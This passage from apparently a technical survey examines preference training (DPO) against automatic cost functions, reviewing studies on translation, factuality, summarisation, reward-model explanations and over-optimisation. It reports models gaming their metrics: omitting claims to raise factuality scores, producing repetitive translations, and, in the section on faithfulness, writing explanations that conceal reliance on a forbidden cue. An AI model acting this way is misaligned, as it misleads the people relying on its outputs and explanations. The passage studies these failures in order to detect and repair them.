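Suppose a model translates "Il a cassé sa pipe", a French idiom meaning that someone has died. Its three samples are "He broke his pipe", "He smashed his pipe" and "He died". The loss is 0.1 between the first two, 0.7 between the first and third, and 0.8 between the second and third. Each sample's cost is its average loss against all three samples, including zero against itself, so the costs are $(0 + 0.1 + 0.7)/3 = 0.27$, $(0.1 + 0 + 0.8)/3 = 0.30$ and $(0.7 + 0.8 + 0)/3 = 0.50$. The two literal translations have lower costs because they are similar to each other, and the only correct translation becomes the rejected output. Agreement between samples is a good guide when a model's mistakes vary from sample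 to sample, but not when it keeps making the same mistake.

In *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) combined this cost with DPO in the method's first year. They sampled 8 to 32 translations per sentence from BLOOMZ-mt, a now long-outdated 7-billion-parameter model. They computed the loss with BLEURT, a neural network that rates a translation against a reference, and used no human translations as training targets. On Chinese news translated into English, the model's BLEURT score against human references rose from 60.3 to 63.9. Before DPO training, the model reached 63.4 when it picked the lowest-cost translation out of 32, so training gave a similar benefit without the extra sampling when translating. COMET, a separate learned metric, rose from 77.0 to 78.7.

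On a French test set, choosing samples by consensus did not consistently improve the output of a version of the model already trained on human translations. DPO then lowered that version's French-to-English COMET score from 86.6 to 83.4. If choosing the lowest-cost sample doesn't improve the output, there is little reason to expect training on the same cost to do so.

### Checking the facts

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) presents two cost functions for biographies and medical answers. The first uses FactScore, an existing method in which GPT-3.5 splits a text into single claims and a smaller model checks each claim against a Wikipedia article. The score is the share of claims that the article supports. For the second, GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, and Llama-1-7B answers it 20 times. The share of answers that match the most common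 one counts as the model's confidence, and the score is the average confidence over all claims.

They sampled ten biographies of each of 296 people, trained on every pair with different scores, and tested on 59 other people. The table gives average numbers of correct and incorrect claims per answer:

| Model and training | Biographies, correct | Biographies, incorrect | Medical, correct | Medical, incorrect |
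|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, supervised | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| Llama-1, DPO on Wikipedia check | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama-1, DPO on confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama-2, supervised | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2, DPO on Wikipedia check | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama-2, DPO on confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

In their summary, Tian and colleagues say this cut the error rate by over 50% for biographies and 20 to 30% for medical questions, but with the Wikipedia check, Llama-2's medical error rate fell by about 40%.

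Both scores are averages over claims, so a model can raise them by leaving out riskier claims. A biography with ten true claims and two false ones is 83% correct, and cutting it to four safe, true claims would raise that to 100%. The models trained on confidence did write fewer correct claims about people, while those trained on the Wikipedia check wrote more.

Another weakness of confidence scores is that a model can be sure of something false. The score Tian and colleagues describe also measures how certain the model is of its answer to a question, not how certain it is of the claim. If a biography says that Yo-Yo Ma was born in Lyon, and 18 of the model's 20 answers say Paris, the claim still scores 0.9. Checking claims against Wikipedia avoids this but works only for subjects with a good article.

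Later work made the labels finer. A chosen biography usually contains some false sentences and a rejected one some true sentences, and DPO pushes each text up or down as a whole. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, had an annotator model, ANAH-v2, mark every sentence as true or false. Their margin counts only the true sentences $s_i$ of the chosen answer and the false sentences $s_j$ of the rejected one:

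$$m = \beta \sum_{i\,\text{true in}\,y^+} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})} \;-\; \beta \sum_{j\,\text{false in}\,y^-} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}$$

If the chosen answer has four true sentences and one false, and the rejected answer has two true and three false, ordinary DPO trains the model towards the false sentence in the chosen answer and away from the two true sentences in the rejected one. Mask-DPO leaves those three sentences out of the training loss.

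On questions about unseen topics, Gu and colleagues' method raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's share of true sentences, as labelled by ANAH-v2, from 49.2% to 77.5%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary DPO. Because ANAH-v2 had also labelled the training data, they scored the same answers with FactScore, and the share of correct claims rose only from 19.4% to 25.6%. The number of false sentences fell by 66% by ANAH-v2's labels, while the number of false claims fell by 13% by FactScore. Gu and colleagues conclude that the model did not seriously exploit the annotator. Both measures improved, but most of the gain appears only on the one used for training.

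Omission occurred here too. On biographies, a task outside the training data, the FactScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, but the number of correct claims per biography fell from 16.8 to 12.2.

Gu and colleagues also tried to improve the chosen answers by showing the model a reference document while it wrote them, but not for the rejected ones. The share of true sentences then fell to 39.4%, below the untrained model's. They suspect the difference in prompts caused the drop. Answers written from a document probably differ in style as well as accuracy, and DPO can learn the style.

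### Several imperfect metrics together

A designer with several unreliable metrics can keep only the pairs on which the metrics agree. Suppose two metrics each score the more accurate summary higher 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 32% of pairs, and when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If they make the same errors, the pairs they agree on are still right only 80% of the time.

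*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) uses one metric that measures similarity between the summary and the source, and another, SummaC, that tests whether the source implies the summary. Their scales are not comparable, so each metric is used only to choose between the two summaries in a pair. The metrics disagreed on 27% to 37% of the pairs, which were discarded. This is close to the rate in the example, but it doesn't show that the metrics' mistakes were independent.

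They judged the results with AlignScore, a metric not used in training. On short summaries of news articles, the small model BART improved from 61.9 to 86.6, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 86.1 to 88.7. Training on one metric alone sometimes lowered scores. With SummaC alone, a DeepSeek model's score on Reddit posts fell from 89.1 to 85.6 in one setting, while training on both metrics with the filter raised it to 90.9. The filter didn't always help, perhaps because it discards data. GPT-J scored 95.6 on Reddit posts without it and 93.7 with it.

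AlignScore, like SummaC, tests whether the source implies the summary, so it may share some of SummaC's mistakes. The new summaries did less well when ChatGPT compared overall quality, beating those of the supervised models only 39% to 51% of the time. ChatGPT's stated reason was that the supervised models' summaries had more detail. Ye and colleagues accept this as a trade-off, since a summary that leaves out details has fewer chances to get one wrong.

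In their experiments, BART reached 86.6 with hard negatives, where the two summaries in each pair were almost identical, but only 72.0 when the summaries were very different. This supports the earlier suggestion that close pairs suit short texts.

### Intervening on the system being explained

When the output is an explanation of some system, the designer can test it by making a change and checking whether the system responds as the explanation predicts. SAEExplainer does this with activations. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reward models, which score answers without giving reasons. Its explainer reads two answers to the same question and names a trait that might account for the difference in reward, such as breaking a solution into ordered steps. A separate language model then adds the trait to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring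 one. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it. Explanations that passed were used as chosen outputs, and an equal number that failed were used as rejected outputs.

With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the explainer, DPO raised the share of explanations that passed in both directions from 32.3% after supervised training to 48.4%, measured on 300 unseen pairs of answers. The share was 35.6% for GPT-4o, which had written the supervised examples. DPO raised the share in all nine combinations of explainer and reward model, by 5 to 16 percentage points. The test used a different rewriting model from the one used in training, so the explainer hadn't merely learned to suit one rewriter.

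The weak point of such a cost is the edit, which can change more than the feature being tested. Adding ordered steps usually makes an answer longer, and removing them makes it shorter. If the reward model is only giving longer answers higher scores, the explanation that it rewards steps will pass both tests and still be wrong.

Good explanations can also help repair a faulty reward model. In one case, the explainer identified padding, polished wording and precise-sounding uncertainty as traits that raised the reward without improving the answer. The researchers added these traits to the worse answer in each pair and retrained the reward model to prefer the better one. Its accuracy on a benchmark of such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the explanations. The explanations helped more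 on a second benchmark, where accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% for ordinary data.

### Explanations that suit the scorer

A cost $C(x,y)$ depends only on the input and the output, so it cannot determine whether a model's explanation of its own answer is honest, which also depends on how the model reached the answer. Two models can give the same answer and explanation for the same input, and the explanation may be true of one model and false of the other, but any such cost would be the same for both.

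Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested how training on such a rule affects explanations. In one task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solves algebra problems with a prompt that includes a "math book" containing the solution, which the model is told not to use. In the other, the model completes a sentence about someone such as a toolmaker with a male or female pronoun, and is told not to rely on stereotypes. To detect whether the forbidden cue affected the answer, the researchers replaced the solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with a neutral word like "person", and ran the model again.

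Even before training, having the solution raised accuracy by 18.1 points, while the share of explanations that acknowledged using it differed by only 1.6 points. Reward models gave high scores to correct answers that did not mention the cue and lower scores to those that acknowledged using it. Each DPO pair consisted of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten responses sampled for a question.

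They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the answer matched the cue, no longer did so once the cue was gone, and the explanation never mentioned the cue. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations, for the model's single most likely response and for the majority answer among 16 samples:

| Training | Pronouns, single | Pronouns, majority | Algebra, single | Algebra, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
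| None | 13.7 | 14.1 | 24.8 | 27.2 |
| DPO, 8B reward model | 13.2 | 9.8 | 25.7 | 34.0 |
| DPO, 27B reward model | 20.8 | 25.0 | 27.2 | 33.9 |
| Same, with a note if the answer changes | 10.7 | 7.5 | 28.3 | 35.2 |
| Same, with a note only if the cue fits the original answer alone | 12.3 | 11.7 | 23.6 | 32.5 |

The larger reward model increased unfaithful explanations on the pronoun task by half for single responses. The smaller reward model caused no such rise, so the effect depends on which reward model is used. On algebra, both reward models raised the majority figure by about seven points.

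The last two rows show the repair. If removing the cue changed the answer, the researchers added a sentence to the response admitting that the model had used the cue, before passing the response to the reward model. The reward model stayed the same, but its input now contained evidence about what had caused the answer. On the pronoun task, the repair made unfaithful explanations less common than before training. It had little effect on algebra, and one possible reason is that answers to hard problems often change by chance from run to run, in which case the added sentence is false. The stricter rule in the last row, which should be less prone to this error, did better on algebra.

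The repair also requires the designer to know in advance which cue to remove. Ferreira and colleagues identify this as the main difficulty in applying the repair elsewhere. The problem is simpler for SAEExplainer and RewardExplainer because the system they explain is separate from the generator and stays fixed while the generator learns.

### Over-optimisation

How much a flawed cost matters depends on how hard training pushes. Write the measured cost as the true cost plus an error $e(x,y)$. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

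$$\hat\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi^*(y \mid x)\; e^{-e(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimum for the true cost. If the metric makes one output look 0.2 cheaper than it is, its odds against an accurately scored output rise by a factor of 7 at a beta of 0.1 and by a factor of 55 at 0.05. A small beta exaggerates the errors in the cost along with the real differences.

Yang and colleagues' translation experiments show this. They trained BLOOMZ-mt with five values of beta and measured the results with BLEURT, which they had also used to build the preference pairs, and with two other metrics. One of these, BLEU, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with the reference.

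| Beta | BLEURT (used for the pairs) | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.3 | 77.0 | 16.4 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 77.9 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 16.4 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 76.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.3 | 64.8 | 73.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 9.9 |

At a beta of 0.9, all three metrics improved. As beta fell to 0.3, BLEURT kept rising while the other two dropped well below their starting values, so choosing a model by BLEURT alone would have meant picking one of the worst. Yang and colleagues noticed that the translations had become repetitive, which hardly lowered their BLEURT scores.

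Models can also deteriorate when no metric is involved in making the pairs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on human preferences between summaries, with DPO, IPO and a third loss, at seven values of beta. GPT-4 judged the results. As the models moved further from the reference, the win rate rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, it roughly followed

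$$\text{win rate} \approx d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Researchers had earlier found the same shape for reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. With small values of beta, the models often did best after a quarter of the first pass through the data. IPO was less prone to the decline, and the largest model trained with it showed almost none.

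Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained part of the implicit reward the models learned, and more of it in smaller models than in larger ones. Correcting for length in the loss changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not prevent the decline. The models tested are small by current standards, and the larger ones were more robust, so the effect may be weaker in today's models.

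A designer can tell the two kinds of failure apart by computing the cost of newly generated outputs. If the cost keeps falling while other signs of quality get worse, the generator is exploiting flaws in the cost function. If the cost rises, the DPO loss is no longer a good surrogate for it, though the cost function itself may be sound.

### A cost that DPO barely lowered

A third possibility is that training achieves very little. In *Latent Molecular Rollout Towards Causal World Models*, Wang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to alter molecules so that their acidity (pKa) moves towards a target. Wang measured how often the change went in the right direction, using a learned predictor rather than laboratory tests.

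Wang compared the generator with a baseline that assumes a pKa of 3.74, a value chosen on the training data, for every input. The baseline predicted the right direction in 171 of 255 cases. The generator was correct in 173 cases before DPO and 182 (71%) after two passes of offline DPO, but the latter result is not statistically significantly different from the baseline ($p = 0.22$). After four passes, the generator was correct in 162 cases, and the number of its outputs that could not be scored rose from 9 to 29.

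Wang warns that a non-significant difference doesn't prove the two are equal. From the reported counts, a rough 95% interval for DPO's advantage after two passes is −2 to +11 percentage points, so a useful gain is still possible. But errors in the predictor can't explain the result, because the predictor also did the final scoring. The same model could also produce better outputs, since 195 of the 255 went in the right direction when the predictor picked the best of eight samples.

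Without the constant baseline, 71% would have looked like success. Anyone using a learned cost should therefore include a baseline that ignores the input. For feature descriptions, this could be one vague description applied to every feature.

### Testing a cost function

The designer can first test a cost without any training by sampling several outputs per input, picking the one with the lowest cost, and checking whether it is better by some other standard. This test would have exposed the problem in Ferreira and colleagues' algebra task. Picking the best of 16 responses with the larger reward model raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that acknowledged using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. A cost that passes may still fail during training, which can optimise it much further than a choice among 16 samples.

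During training, the other standard should be a metric that works differently from the cost. COMET and BLEU exposed the repetitive translations, even though COMET, like BLEURT, is a learned metric. Simple counts are also useful. The number of correct claims per biography showed that models were leaving things out, which the percentage of correct claims had hidden.

People can then check a sample. Tian and colleagues cite about nine minutes and four dollars for a professional to check one biography. At that rate, labelling all 2,960 of their training biographies would have taken 444 hours and cost nearly $12,000. Checking 100 biographies from before training and 100 from after would take 30 hours and cost about $800.

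A metric can agree with people on ordinary outputs and fail on outputs that training has adapted to it, so outputs from both before and after training need checking. Tian and colleagues compared FactScore with human checkers on Llama-1's biographies. Accuracy rose from 67% before DPO to 92% after according to FactScore, and from 58% to 85% according to the human checkers. FactScore overestimated accuracy by about the same amount each time, so the improvement was real. For medical answers, FactScore rose by 27 points and the human figure by 18. About a third of that measured gain may reflect adaptation to the metric, though the human sample may have been too small to tell.

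Training on randomly assigned labels, as in the forecasting experiments, tests whether an improvement depends on the cost, but not whether the cost measures the right thing. The repetitive translations would have passed this control, since random labels would probably not have raised BLEURT by four points.
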